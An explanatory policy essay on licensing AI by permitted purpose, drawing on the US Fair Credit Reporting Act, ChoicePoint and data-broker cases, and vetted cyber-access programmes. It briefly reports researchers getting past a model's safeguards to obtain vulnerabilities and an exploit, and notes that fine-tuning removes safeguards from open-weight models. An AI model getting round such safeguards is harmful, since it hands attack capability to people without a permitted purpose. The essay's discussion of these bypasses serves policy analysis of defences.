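# Restricting AI by permitted purpose instead of by capability

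## What would it mean to license an AI system by purpose?

A licence is permission, given in advance, to do something that is otherwise prohibited. In AI policy, the thing licensed is usually the product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the standard proposal "approval regulation". Under this proposal, a government agency must approve a model before its developer may train it, release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or sell access to it, roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

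Licensing an AI system by purpose would let its developer make it as capable as possible, but people could use it only for purposes on an approved list. The United States has controlled credit reports this way since 1970. A lender may obtain one to assess a loan application, but curiosity about a neighbour is not a permitted purpose. Under the same arrangement, an AI model able to break into computer networks would be available only to people testing their own networks.

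### Three rules for one model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sorts proposals for regulating advanced AI into model-based, use-based and entity-based regulation, according to whether they target the model, its uses or the company behind it. The terms used here are slightly narrower. A capability rule applies because of what a model can do, or because of a measurable proxy for that, usually the computing power used to train it. An entity rule applies because of the kind of company that develops the system. A purpose rule allows people to use a system, or its data, only for stated purposes.

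The differences are easiest to see in a single model. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards (training and filters that block certain requests) and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Models of this class can find flaws in software and write exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to break in. Knowing about a flaw helps the software's owner fix it, but it also helps a gang that wants to lock the owner's files and demand a ransom.

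A capability rule applies long before anyone uses the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations takes on extra duties, because the law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that all such thresholds apply to training and none to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests. A purpose rule applies entirely at inference.

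Governments can also restrict a finished model directly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its current models, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government issued the order because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they got the model to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply an exploit. The order restricted access by nationality, regardless of what people wanted the models for, so a company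 patching its own servers lost access along with everyone else. Before lifting the order on 30 June, the government let a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, a small step from a capability rule towards a purpose rule.

An entity rule would apply to Anthropic as a company rather than to its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach, and their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. Such a rule could impose duties on matters that inspecting a model would not reveal, such as how the company protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. It would not cover a small firm whose model was equally good at finding flaws, or anything that customers did.

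Under a purpose rule, Anthropic could keep offering the model, and the software's owner could keep using it, as long as "testing systems you own" was on the list of permitted purposes. The gang would have no listed purpose, but it might falsely claim one, and many of the mechanisms described below exist for that reason.

Licensing by purpose separates what a model is permitted to do from what it can do, and OpenAI has shown that the same model can have different permissions for different users. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as putting less weight on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets access to sensitive capabilities. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared two responses to a request for a working exploit of a published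 flaw. GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards declined, while the same model on a vetted defender's account wrote and documented the exploit. The company also said that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized version, was not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary model, only more permissive.

Licensing by purpose is attractive because it lets people who need a useful capability keep using it, whereas a capability rule strict enough to stop the gang would also stop the hospital, the bank and the software company. It also regulates conduct, which courts have long experience judging. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many of the foreseeable bad uses of AI, including identity fraud, are already illegal.

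### Banned uses and permitted uses

Rules about use can list either banned uses or permitted ones. The two kinds of list look similar but treat unlisted uses in opposite ways. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is mostly a list of banned uses. It prohibits, among other things, designing weapons, faking grassroots political campaigns and exploiting flaws in a system without the owner's authorisation, and customers can do anything that is on none of its lists. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a list of banned uses with the force of law. It covers practices in selling AI systems, putting them into service or using them, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

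The other form, which is rarer, lists permitted uses and bans everything else. Only this form is a purpose rule. Article 5 contains a small example. Police may not use AI to identify people remotely in public places in real time (by matching faces on live camera footage, for instance) except for three objectives. As INNOQ paraphrases them in its online edition of the Act, these are the targeted search for missing people or victims of abduction and trafficking, the prevention of a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and the identification of suspects in certain crimes that carry at least four years in prison. Even then, the police must as a rule first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, as the reference entry *Prohibited AI Practices* explains, though in urgent cases they have 24 hours to request the authorisation.

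The two forms differ most in how they treat uses that nobody foresaw. Until somebody amends the list, a banned-use list allows new kinds of harm and a permitted-use list blocks new kinds of benefit. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that legislators will struggle to foresee what people will do with general-purpose models, and that a rule about use can write today's assumptions into law. They were writing about use-based regulation in general, but the warning surely applies most strongly to a permitted-use list, which has to name the good uses in advance. A permitted-use list also requires users to show that they have a right to use the system, whereas a banned-use list requires the company or the state to show that a user did something wrong.

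Some use-based laws take neither form, because they keep a use legal but attach duties to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have made businesses write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems involved in decisions about matters like jobs, loans and health care. They argue that the wording was loose enough to cover an employer who merely advertised a vacancy on social media. The bill would not have licensed AI by purpose, since a business that did the paperwork could have used AI for any purpose it liked.

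In practice, companies combine banned-use and permitted-use lists. Anthropic uses a banned-use list for its general service and a permitted-use list for security work that its safeguards would otherwise block. "Licensing by purpose" can therefore mean either a system that does nothing without a listed purpose, or an ordinary system that requires one only for a few restricted capabilities. The second kind already exists and is a much smaller undertaking.

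### One request, from start to finish

Licensing an AI system by purpose requires five parts: a list of permitted purposes, a certification, vetting, a record of use, and a penalty for misuse. In the certification, the user formally states who they are and what they will use the access for. In vetting, the supplier checks that this statement is true before access begins. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which governs restricted access for security work, has all five parts, so it can be used to show how a request is handled.

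Suppose a hospital's security team wants a model to do a penetration test, which means attacking the hospital's own network as an intruder would and reporting how far it got. Anthropic forbids anyone to use its models to gain unauthorised access to healthcare systems. The test may be technically identical to a forbidden attack, and differs only because the hospital has authorised it.

Licensing an AI system by purpose starts with a list of permitted uses. Anthropic divides the security work it permits into tiers. The lowest tier covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real, and would be enough for most of a hospital's security work. Authorised penetration testing is in the next tier up, which is open only to organisations, including companies with an in-house "red team" employed to attack the company's own systems.

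Next, the hospital completes a certification. An administrator gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, describes the work, and names the testing team, its leader and its approximate size. The hospital must also attest to certain precautions of its own, including background checks and phishing-resistant logins, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

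Anthropic then checks that the hospital has a real security programme. A current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would be enough, as would a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year. Anthropic also wants evidence that the testers are competent, such as professional certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test. A LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. An operator of critical infrastructure must also show its entry in the registry for its sector. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though in late 2026 high demand was causing delays. These documents show that the hospital and its team are genuine, but Anthropic relies on the hospital's word that somebody approved a particular test.

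Once the hospital is approved, its administrator turns on access for the named team, whose members can then submit their request to the model. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Trusted Access, adds one more step. According to OpenAI's guide to the scheme, approval alone does not relax the safeguards, and an approved user must turn that setting on for the request they are making. This small step means that someone has claimed the permitted purpose for that specific request, not only on a form months earlier.

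The record begins with the request. Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in its programme by default so that it can watch for misuse, but it exempts some organisations. A hospital may well want an exemption, because the log of a successful break-in shows the hospital's weak points and might contain patients' details.

Now suppose one of the testers uses the model on the network of a clinic across town. The list does not cover this, since the approval extends only to the hospital's own systems. The vetting could not have prevented it, because everything the hospital submitted was true. Only the record could expose the tester, and only if someone looks at it and can tell whose network that is. As a penalty, Anthropic may then narrow or withdraw the hospital's access at its sole discretion. A statute could add fines or prosecution, which a company cannot impose by itself.

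### Where there is a gatekeeper

Anthropic handled the hospital's request and could have refused it. That made Anthropic the gatekeeper, the party that a law or a contract makes responsible for turning away anyone without a permitted purpose. There can be a gatekeeper only if someone other than the user handles the request, which depends on how the user reaches the model.

The simplest route to a model is the developer's own app or API (the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the model), because one company holds the account, receives the request and controls the safeguards. Many businesses instead reach the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, so controlling access depends on both firms and on how well their systems work together. For example, Anthropic's programme requires by default that people can review the warnings its automated filters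 raise. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such review, so access to the programme through Bedrock remains restricted.

Purpose is harder to judge when the model sits inside another firm's product, because the developer knows that firm but may know very little about the person using the product. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* makes this point about third-party platforms, where OpenAI can see less of the user, their environment and the purpose of the request. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by restricting this kind of access. OpenAI bars customers from sharing Daybreak access with anyone outside their own organisation. Anthropic approves outside services one by one, and does not yet accept any product that lets the firm's customers prompt the model themselves. The firm in the middle could also act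 as gatekeeper, if its contract required it to and somebody checked that it did.

With an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, there may be no gatekeeper, because users run the model on their own machines and send no requests to anyone else. The files include the safeguards trained into the model, but Ansari finds that fine-tuning, which is further training that users can do themselves, removes them.

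Large models need more computing power than most people own, so whoever rents it out could act as a gatekeeper. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something close to all five parts for cloud companies: verified identities, declared purposes, logs, refusal to provide large-scale computing to unverified customers, and penalties that rise from fines to prosecution. But that proposal is about training new models, which involves few customers and long jobs. Ansari observes that requests to a finished model arrive in enormous numbers, many of them generated by other programs, and nobody has yet worked out how to run the same checks on those. Developers also keep compressing useful abilities into models small enough to run on consumer hardware, without a cloud company. A state could still prosecute the owner of such a machine for what they did with it, but only afterwards.

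## How has the purpose rule for US credit reports worked?

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 contains all five parts of a purpose rule. It covers reports about individuals, especially credit reports, which show what someone has borrowed and whether they paid it back. It also covers many background checks on tenants and job applicants. The gatekeepers are the companies that sell these reports, which the Act calls consumer reporting agencies. The best known are the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, has enforced the Act from the start. Since 2011 it has shared that work with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which also took over most of the rule-writing.

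### The list of purposes

Section 604 of the Act lists the permissible purposes, and a supplier may provide a report for those "and no other". The list takes up only about two pages in the FTC's compilation of the statute, *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018). A supplier may provide a report in response to a court order or a federal grand jury's subpoena, or on the written instructions of the person the report describes. Otherwise it usually needs reason to believe that the customer will use the report for credit, employment, insurance, a government licence or benefit that depends on the applicant's finances, or the valuation of an existing loan. A few entries are for public bodies, such as those that set child support. A catch-all covers anyone with another "legitimate business need" for the report.

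A list this short leaves a lot to interpretation. The FTC's staff wrote more than 430 opinion letters about the Act and gathered their views in *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011). The table pairs uses that the staff accept with similar uses that they reject.

| Purpose | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | A lender assesses an application or collects a debt | The same lender looks for customers for its other products |
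| Employment | An employer checks an applicant who has agreed in writing | A prosecutor's office checks grand jurors, who receive a small payment for serving |
| Insurance | An insurer sets the price of a policy | An insurer checks whether a claim is honest |
| Government licence or benefit | A welfare office checks whether an applicant qualifies | A state checks the directors of a company bidding for a contract |
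| Other legitimate business need | A landlord checks someone who has applied for a flat | A lawyer checks whether a possible defendant is worth suing |

On its own, "legitimate business need" could cover almost anything a business does, but the words after it require either an existing account or a transaction that the person described in the report started. The FTC's staff applied this rule to car dealers. A salesperson may not pull the report of someone who is only looking round the showroom, whether to bargain better or to decide if the visitor is worth their time. A test drive usually doesn't justify pulling a report either. The dealer has a permissible purpose once the visitor asks about credit for a particular car or offers to pay by personal cheque. If the buyer pays cash, the dealer has no permissible purpose because it doesn't need to know whether that person pays their debts.

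The dealer can avoid all of this by getting the visitor's written consent, which is itself a permissible purpose. The consent has to be specific. Signing under "I authorize you to procure a consumer report on me" is enough, but merely acknowledging that the dealer may obtain reports "where appropriate" is not. The hospital's authorisation to attack its own network, in the earlier example, works in much the same way, since the party the rule protects gives up the protection.

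Congress attached extra conditions to some purposes. An employer must tell the applicant about the report in a separate document and get written permission. It must also give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of the report. Marketing is not a permissible purpose, with one exception called prescreening. A lender or insurer may buy a list of people who meet its criteria if it will make each of them a firm offer, which it must honour for anyone who still meets those criteria. The list may include little more than names and addresses, and anyone can opt out.

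The Act binds customers as well as suppliers. A person may obtain or use a report only for a permissible purpose that they have certified. Having such a purpose does not entitle them to a report, though, because the Act permits suppliers to sell reports but does not require them to.

### How expected use brings a file under the Act

The Act treats information as a consumer report only if it meets two tests. First, it must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life. Second, someone must have used it, expected to use it or collected it at least partly to help decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the Act lists. The list of purposes therefore determines which files the Act covers and also limits what people may do with them.

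One odd result is that the ban on buying a neighbour's credit report out of curiosity does not cover every file about the neighbour. Suppose a website collects addresses and court records purely for curious people, and has no reason to expect that landlords or employers will use them. The website is not selling consumer reports, so the Act does not stop you from buying its file on your neighbour. According to FTC staff, a supplier can stay outside the Act by making customers certify that they will not use its files for any of the listed purposes, auditing them, and acting against those who break their word. A credit bureau's customers, by contrast, have to certify that they will use its reports for one of those purposes.

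Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026) note in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* that courts have long looked at whether the supplier intended its information for a listed purpose. On that reading, a customer who breaks a promise about how it will use a file does not turn the file into a consumer report. In 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule under which the customer's actual use would be enough to make the file a consumer report, but it later withdrew the proposal.

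The FTC has also had trouble with the definition. From 1973 it held that a state motor vehicle department could be a consumer reporting agency if it sold driving records to insurers. FTC staff dropped this view in 2011 because it would have required a journalist to have a permissible purpose to look at public records.

Legislators could avoid the problem in a purpose rule for AI by using a capability, such as writing working exploits, to decide which models the rule covers. They would then use the list of purposes only to decide who may have access.

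### What the gatekeeper must do

Section 607(a) requires the supplier to find out who a new customer is before selling it a first report. The customer must also certify its purposes and promise to use the reports for nothing else. The supplier must then make "a reasonable effort" to verify the customer's identity and the certified uses. Even if the customer passes, the supplier may not sell it a report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the customer will use it for something else.

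The Act does not define a reasonable effort. FTC staff say what counts depends on the circumstances and suggest visiting the customer's premises, calling references, looking the business up in licensing records, and reading the paperwork for contradictions.

How often a customer must certify its purpose depends on whether it might want reports for different purposes. A bank nearly always wants them for lending, so the staff let it certify once for all future requests. A lawyer or private investigator might be collecting a debt one day and looking for damaging information about a witness the next, so they must certify a purpose for every report. OpenAI similarly requires approved users to turn on a setting for each sensitive request, but it requires this of all of them. A customer may certify several purposes, but only those for which it actually intends to order reports. The staff don't let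 it certify every purpose in the statute as a precaution.

If the supplier begins to doubt a customer, it must do more, such as requiring a certification for each report or auditing the customer's use. The staff also expect suppliers to restrict access to their databases and watch for unusual activity. The Act itself effectively requires suppliers to record use, because anyone may ask a supplier to identify everyone who obtained their report in the past year, or in the past two years if it was for a job. The person described in the report may therefore spot misuse that the supplier missed.

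People who break the Act can face prosecution, government lawsuits and private lawsuits. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully obtains a person's information from a supplier under false pretences commits a crime and faces up to two years in prison. The same maximum applies to a supplier's employee who deliberately gives a file to someone with no right to it. The FTC can sue for civil penalties, but only for knowing violations that amount to a pattern or practice. The

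 maximum was $2,500 per violation, which the FTC has since raised for inflation. Congress added this power in 1996, so for the Act's first 25 years the FTC could order a supplier to stop but could not seek a fine for breaking the Act. State officials may sue on behalf of their residents, and residents may sue for themselves. A supplier can also sue a customer who lied to it and recover its losses or $1,000, whichever is more.

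### ChoicePoint

ChoicePoint sold personal records gathered from courts, insurers, the credit bureaus and other sources. It had more than 50,000 customers, including banks, landlords, insurers, debt collectors and private investigators. Each had submitted an application with documents to show that it was a legitimate business with a lawful purpose. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006), identity thieves applied the same way with false credentials, and ChoicePoint approved them.

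The problem was easy to notice. Some applicants gave an apartment number or a rented mailbox as their business address, or a mobile phone as the business's only telephone. Others left essential boxes blank, sometimes including the one for their last name. Supposedly separate companies sent their applications from the same fax machine. As proof that a business was real, ChoicePoint accepted overdue utility bills, phone bills charged at the residential rate, and incorporation papers showing that the company was suspended or inactive. It also accepted tax documents showing that the business's registration had ended a few days before it applied. ChoicePoint even approved applicants whom its internal reports linked to possible fraud involving someone else's Social Security number.

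More warning signs appeared after the thieves had their accounts. ChoicePoint kept selling to a customer whose phone was disconnected, whose business address was wrong, and whose credit card was in the name of someone with no connection to the account. That customer repeatedly changed addresses or phone numbers and paid with money orders from several issuers. ChoicePoint's staff had marked another customer's application documents as suspicious. Between 2001 and 2005, the police and other authorities sent the company subpoenas that alerted it to fraudulent accounts.

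One customer claimed to be a landlord and, over a fairly short period, obtained far more reports than the number of flats listed on its application. This didn't prove fraud, since a landlord may check several applicants for each flat, but it was a good reason to ask. Even though the vetting had failed, ChoicePoint could still have caught this customer by comparing the two numbers, which it already had. That check was possible only because the application stated the number of flats. If the customer had certified only "tenant screening", no number of reports would have contradicted its claim.

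The FTC also alleged that ChoicePoint had not audited its customers to see what they did with the reports, and had no special checks for customers such as lawyers and private investigators, who often have both proper and improper uses for them. Meanwhile, ChoicePoint told the public that every customer had to complete "a rigorous credentialing process".

The victims learned of the thefts through a different law. In February 2005, a California statute required ChoicePoint to tell about 35,000 Californians that it might have given their data to people without a lawful purpose. ChoicePoint then notified about 111,000 people elsewhere and later another 17,000, or 163,000 in all. The thieves had obtained nearly 10,000 credit reports, and at least 800 cases of identity theft followed.

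ChoicePoint settled in 2006 without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC announced that the company would pay a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the agency's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers. ChoicePoint also had to verify the identity of businesses that applied for reports, visit some of their premises, and audit how its customers used the reports. An outside expert had to review its data security every two years until 2026.

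If each of the nearly 10,000 credit reports counts as one violation, ChoicePoint faced a penalty of at most about $25 million, at $2,500 a violation. A court might have allowed more, because the complaint also treated the failure to verify a customer as a violation, and a single sale could involve both. ChoicePoint paid about $1,000 a report, or 40 per cent of the $2,500 maximum for a single violation. That would probably make vetting worth paying for if the company expected to be caught every time. If it expected to be caught one time in ten, the expected cost would fall to about $100 a report.

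The purpose rule also covered only some of what ChoicePoint disclosed. ChoicePoint gave out identifying details for all 163,000 people, such as birth dates and Social Security numbers, which identity thieves need most, but only about one credit report for every sixteen people. The FTC's staff generally do not regard identifying details alone as a consumer report. For the other records, the FTC relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, and the $2,500 penalty probably did not apply to most of those records.

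### When the gatekeeper breaks the rule

The thieves who bought data from ChoicePoint lied about their purposes. In several other cases, the supplier knew that the buyer wanted the data for a purpose that wasn't on the list and sold it anyway. Because a supplier earns money from each sale, it always has a reason to interpret the list generously.

The FTC's longest fight over this rule was with TransUnion, which sold lists for targeted marketing. The FTC filed a complaint in 1992, and the case, which included a free-speech challenge, ended in the FTC's favor in 2002, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. FTC staff now treat a list of names and addresses as a series of consumer reports if the supplier chose the names using information that is also used in credit decisions. A list of everyone with an active loan qualifies, even if it gives no details of the loans.

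Teletrack, a smaller company, sold credit reports to payday lenders, rent-to-own shops and car lenders whose customers had poor credit. It also put information from that business into a separate marketing database. InfoLawGroup's *FCRA Violations Result in $1.8 Million FTC Penalty* (2011) describes one of the database's products, lists of people who had previously sought payday loans. Marketers who bought such a list knew that everyone on it had recently been short of money. Because Teletrack had gathered the information for lending decisions, it remained a consumer report when the company sold it for marketing. Teletrack agreed to pay $1.8 million in a settlement that the FTC said was meant to keep sensitive credit information from being sold for marketing.

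A year later the FTC penalised a supplier and the companies that had bought its prescreened lists of people who were behind on their mortgages. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the buyers agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.2 million, and the supplier, which was the gatekeeper, gave up $392,803, about a third as much.

The case of Instant Checkmate, a website that sold background reports, shows that expected use can bring a company under the Act. The company advertised its reports to employers and landlords who wanted to look into applicants, as the FTC told businesses in 2014. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the FTC considered it a consumer reporting agency because it expected people to use its reports in decisions about housing and jobs. The FTC alleged that the company failed in its most basic duties under the Act by not requiring users to identify themselves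 or certify a purpose, and the company paid a $525,000 fine. In 2023 the FTC brought a second action against it as part of a $5.8 million case, according to *FTC Orders Data Brokers to Pay $5.8 million* (2023). The first fine had clearly not made the company careful, but the second case involved claims about the accuracy of reports as well as the FCRA, so it does not prove that the company had gone on selling to people without a purpose.

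In the latest purpose case in the survey by Kuehn and colleagues, the CFPB sued Acima, a lease-to-own company, in July 2024. It alleged, among other things, that Acima had bought prescreened lists and used them for ordinary marketing instead of firm offers of credit. Acima asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the CFPB's funding was unconstitutional and that it had no authority over leases of this kind. The CFPB dropped the case with prejudice in March 2025, before the judge ruled, which means it cannot bring the same claims again.

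### What private suits add

The FTC and the CFPB can bring only so many cases, but people can also sue over violations involving their own credit reports. If a company breaks the Act wilfully, each victim can claim either their actual losses or a sum between $100 and $1,000, and the court may add punitive damages. An individual who lies to get someone's report, or knowingly obtains it without a permissible purpose, owes the victim at least $1,000. Anyone who breaks the Act through negligence owes only the losses the victim can prove. A defendant who loses also pays the victim's legal fees.

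The fixed sums matter because the harm from misuse of a report is often hard to measure in money. A person whose report reached a nosy acquaintance has lost some privacy but perhaps no money. Small sums also add up when many people sue together. If the subject of each of ChoicePoint's nearly 10,000 credit reports had won $1,000, the company would have owed about $10 million, as much as it paid in federal penalties.

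But victims must sue within two years of discovering the violation or five years of the violation itself, whichever comes first. If a thief bought someone's report in early 2001 and ChoicePoint told the victim in February 2005, the victim would have had only about a year left to sue. A victim who never found out would have lost the claim after five years.

Since 2016 the Supreme Court has narrowed who can sue. The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes, so a claimant needs "standing", which requires an injury of their own. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Robins said that a people-search website had published false information about him, including that he was married and well off. The Court held that a company's breach of the FCRA gives someone standing only if it caused them a concrete harm, which need not be financial.

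In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this test to 8,185 people whom TransUnion had wrongly marked as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court allowed those people to claim damages. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court ruled five to four that those people had suffered no concrete harm from the alerts and could not recover damages for them.

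Both cases concerned accuracy, but they also affect the purpose rule. A person whose report went to someone without a permissible purpose is in a fairly good position to sue, because courts have long treated intrusions on privacy as a real injury. In *Nayab v. Capital One* (2019), a federal appeals court held that obtaining a report for an unauthorised purpose was enough harm to sue over. Suing over poor vetting alone is much harder. Suppose a supplier checks no identities, but no impostor has yet bought your report. The supplier is breaking section 607(a), but after *Ramirez* you almost certainly cannot claim damages for that in federal court. Private suits therefore punish misuse after it happens, and enforcing the duty to prevent it is left largely to the government.

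### The federal retreat since 2025

The CFPB had been moving towards a stricter reading of the Act. In a 2022 advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Permissible Purposes for Furnishing, Using, and Obtaining Consumer Reports*, it said that a permissible purpose applies to one particular person. If a landlord asks about one John Smith and the supplier sends the file of another, the landlord has no permissible purpose for that file, because the wrong John Smith never applied for the flat. Sloppy name matching would break both the purpose rule and the Act's separate accuracy rule.

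The bureau withdrew that opinion on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it would not enforce or rely on the guidance while reviewing it. More broadly, the bureau said it would cut its enforcement to what statutes require. It argued that much of its work overlapped with that of the FTC, the Justice Department, other financial regulators and the states.

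The withdrawal did not change the Act, so section 604 still contains the same list and suppliers still have to verify their customers. A court could also adopt the 2022 interpretation, since the opinion was only the CFPB's reading of the Act. But suppliers no longer have a clear official warning about mismatched files, and they have less reason to fear a case from the CFPB.

In October 2025 the bureau also discouraged states from filling the gap with their own laws. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* (2025) interprets the Act as generally overriding state laws that touch on broad areas of credit reporting. This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's argument in May that it could do less because states and others were doing the same work. States can still sue under the federal Act, but the bureau now considers many of their own credit-reporting rules invalid.

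By spring 2026 the bureau had rescinded or withdrawn most of its rules and guidance on credit reporting and dropped a number of its cases, according to Kuehn and colleagues. It was still suing Experian over how the company handles complaints about errors, but that case does not involve permissible purposes. In late 2026, enforcement of the purpose rule therefore rests mainly with the FTC, state officials and private claimants. The FTC's record suggests a modest pace, with 87 cases in the Act's first 40 years, or about two a year. Many of those concerned missing notices or wrong information instead of improper purposes.

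### What enforcement has changed

Enforcement has changed how suppliers are expected to check their customers. In 2011, FTC staff said suppliers across the industry should check applications for discrepancies, illogical information, suspicious patterns and factual anomalies. The complaint against ChoicePoint had used nearly the same words to describe that company's failures. The TransUnion and Teletrack cases also established that the permitted purposes still apply when a supplier turns credit files into marketing lists.

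It is much less clear whether fewer people now obtain reports without a permissible purpose. Nobody has a count of improper requests before or after ChoicePoint. The 163,000 notifications went to people whose data ChoicePoint might have exposed, and the 800 identity thefts were a minimum. The number of federal cases is no substitute for a count, because it depends on how hard the agencies look. If the FTC and the CFPB brought no purpose cases in 2027, every supplier might be obeying the law, or both agencies might have stopped checking.

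The known cases are also an unusual sample because they were visible from outside the company. Identity theft leaves victims who complain to the police, Teletrack had to offer its lists to buyers, and Instant Checkmate advertised publicly to employers and landlords. Suppose instead that a bank employee looks up a former spouse through the bank's account. The bank passed its vetting honestly and certified once that it needs reports for lending, so the supplier's record shows just another request from a lender. If the former spouse asks who obtained the report, they learn the bank's name and might assume it ran a routine credit check. The request looks suspicious only if someone checks the bank's own files and finds no loan application.

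## How do resellers and data brokers weaken a purpose rule?

The bank in that example bought its reports directly from the supplier, but many customers don't. A mortgage broker may buy from a reseller, which gets reports from all three national bureaus and combines them into one. Each bureau knows the reseller, but it has probably never dealt with the broker, let alone the employee who types in a name. With each company added to the chain, the supplier has to rely more on what others tell it about who wants the report and why.

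Resellers also give an impostor more places to apply. Suppose a supplier sells through 20 resellers, and each would catch a particular false customer 95 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts the impostor is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, and one account is enough if every reseller sells the same files. Real checks have sometimes failed far more often. The CFPB's *Protecting Americans from Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024) describes a reporter who, before Congress passed the FCRA, requested reports from 20 agencies in the name of a fictitious company that supposedly offered credit. Ten of the requests succeeded.

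### What section 607(e) requires

Congress added rules for resellers in 1996, in section 607(e) of the FCRA. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires a company that obtains a report to resell it to tell the original supplier who the end user is and each permissible purpose for which the end user will receive it. The reseller must also have reasonable procedures to ensure that it resells reports only for permissible purposes. If the reseller's customer will pass the report on, that customer must identify each end user and certify each purpose and that the report will be used for nothing else. The reseller must make reasonable efforts to verify these statements before selling the report.

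So resellers pass the report down to the end user and pass the end user's name and purpose up to the supplier. This also helps the person described in the report, because a supplier that tells them who obtained it must include the end users that resellers have named. Otherwise, someone looking for misuse might find only an unfamiliar reseller. The Act makes one exception, for federal agencies deciding whether someone may see classified information. If the agency certifies in writing that secrecy is necessary, the reseller must keep the agency's name from the supplier.

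The supplier depends on the reseller for all of this, and the reseller earns nothing unless the sale goes ahead. In the FTC's 2012 case over lists of people behind on their mortgages, Equifax sold the lists to a Florida company called Direct Lending Source and its affiliates. The lists included credit scores and showed whether people were 30, 60 or 90 days late (Mondaq, 2012). The FTC alleged that Direct Lending and its affiliates bought more than 17,000 lists between January 2008 and early 2010 and resold them. Some went to companies offering debt relief or foreclosure services, and authorities in California and Maryland had already warned or acted against some of these buyers. Other lists went to brokers, who resold them to unidentified companies.

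According to the FTC, Direct Lending hadn't told Equifax who the end users were. The agency alleged that Equifax knew this, or should have known, and kept selling. Equifax had learned that Direct Lending was breaking its internal rules on such lists but failed to investigate properly. A supplier can notice that an end user hasn't been named without knowing anything else about that user. Direct Lending's $1.2 million penalty came to about $70 per list, and one list could name many people.

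### A false customer who came with the company

Hieu Minh Ngo ran websites from Vietnam that sold Americans' Social Security numbers, birth dates and bank details to other criminals. He got much of his data by posing as a US-based private investigator and opening an account with Court Ventures, a Californian company that repackaged public records. Court Ventures had an agreement with another data broker, US Info Search, that let each company's customers search the other's files. Ngo could therefore search US Info Search's data on about 200 million people without applying to US Info Search.

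That agreement had its own purpose rule. Marc Martin, the chief executive of US Info Search, told KrebsOnSecurity (2013), a news site about online crime, that the data was for preventing fraud and verifying identity, and that only licensed and credentialed US businesses could buy it. Section 607(e) probably didn't apply, because Ngo was buying identifying details instead of credit reports, so Court Ventures had no clear statutory duty to tell US Info Search who he was.

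In March 2012 Experian bought Court Ventures for its public records database and took on its customers, including Ngo. Court Ventures had already been selling to him for more than a year, and the sales continued for almost ten more months, until the US Secret Service alerted Experian. According to Martin, the Secret Service said Ngo had paid his monthly bills by wire transfer from Singapore, which was odd for an American private investigator.

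According to KrebsOnSecurity (2014), an Experian executive later told a Senate committee that the company hadn't had access to everything it needed to vet Court Ventures fully before the purchase. This may explain why Experian missed Ngo in March 2012, but not why it kept missing him in the following months, when it owned the account and could have checked it.

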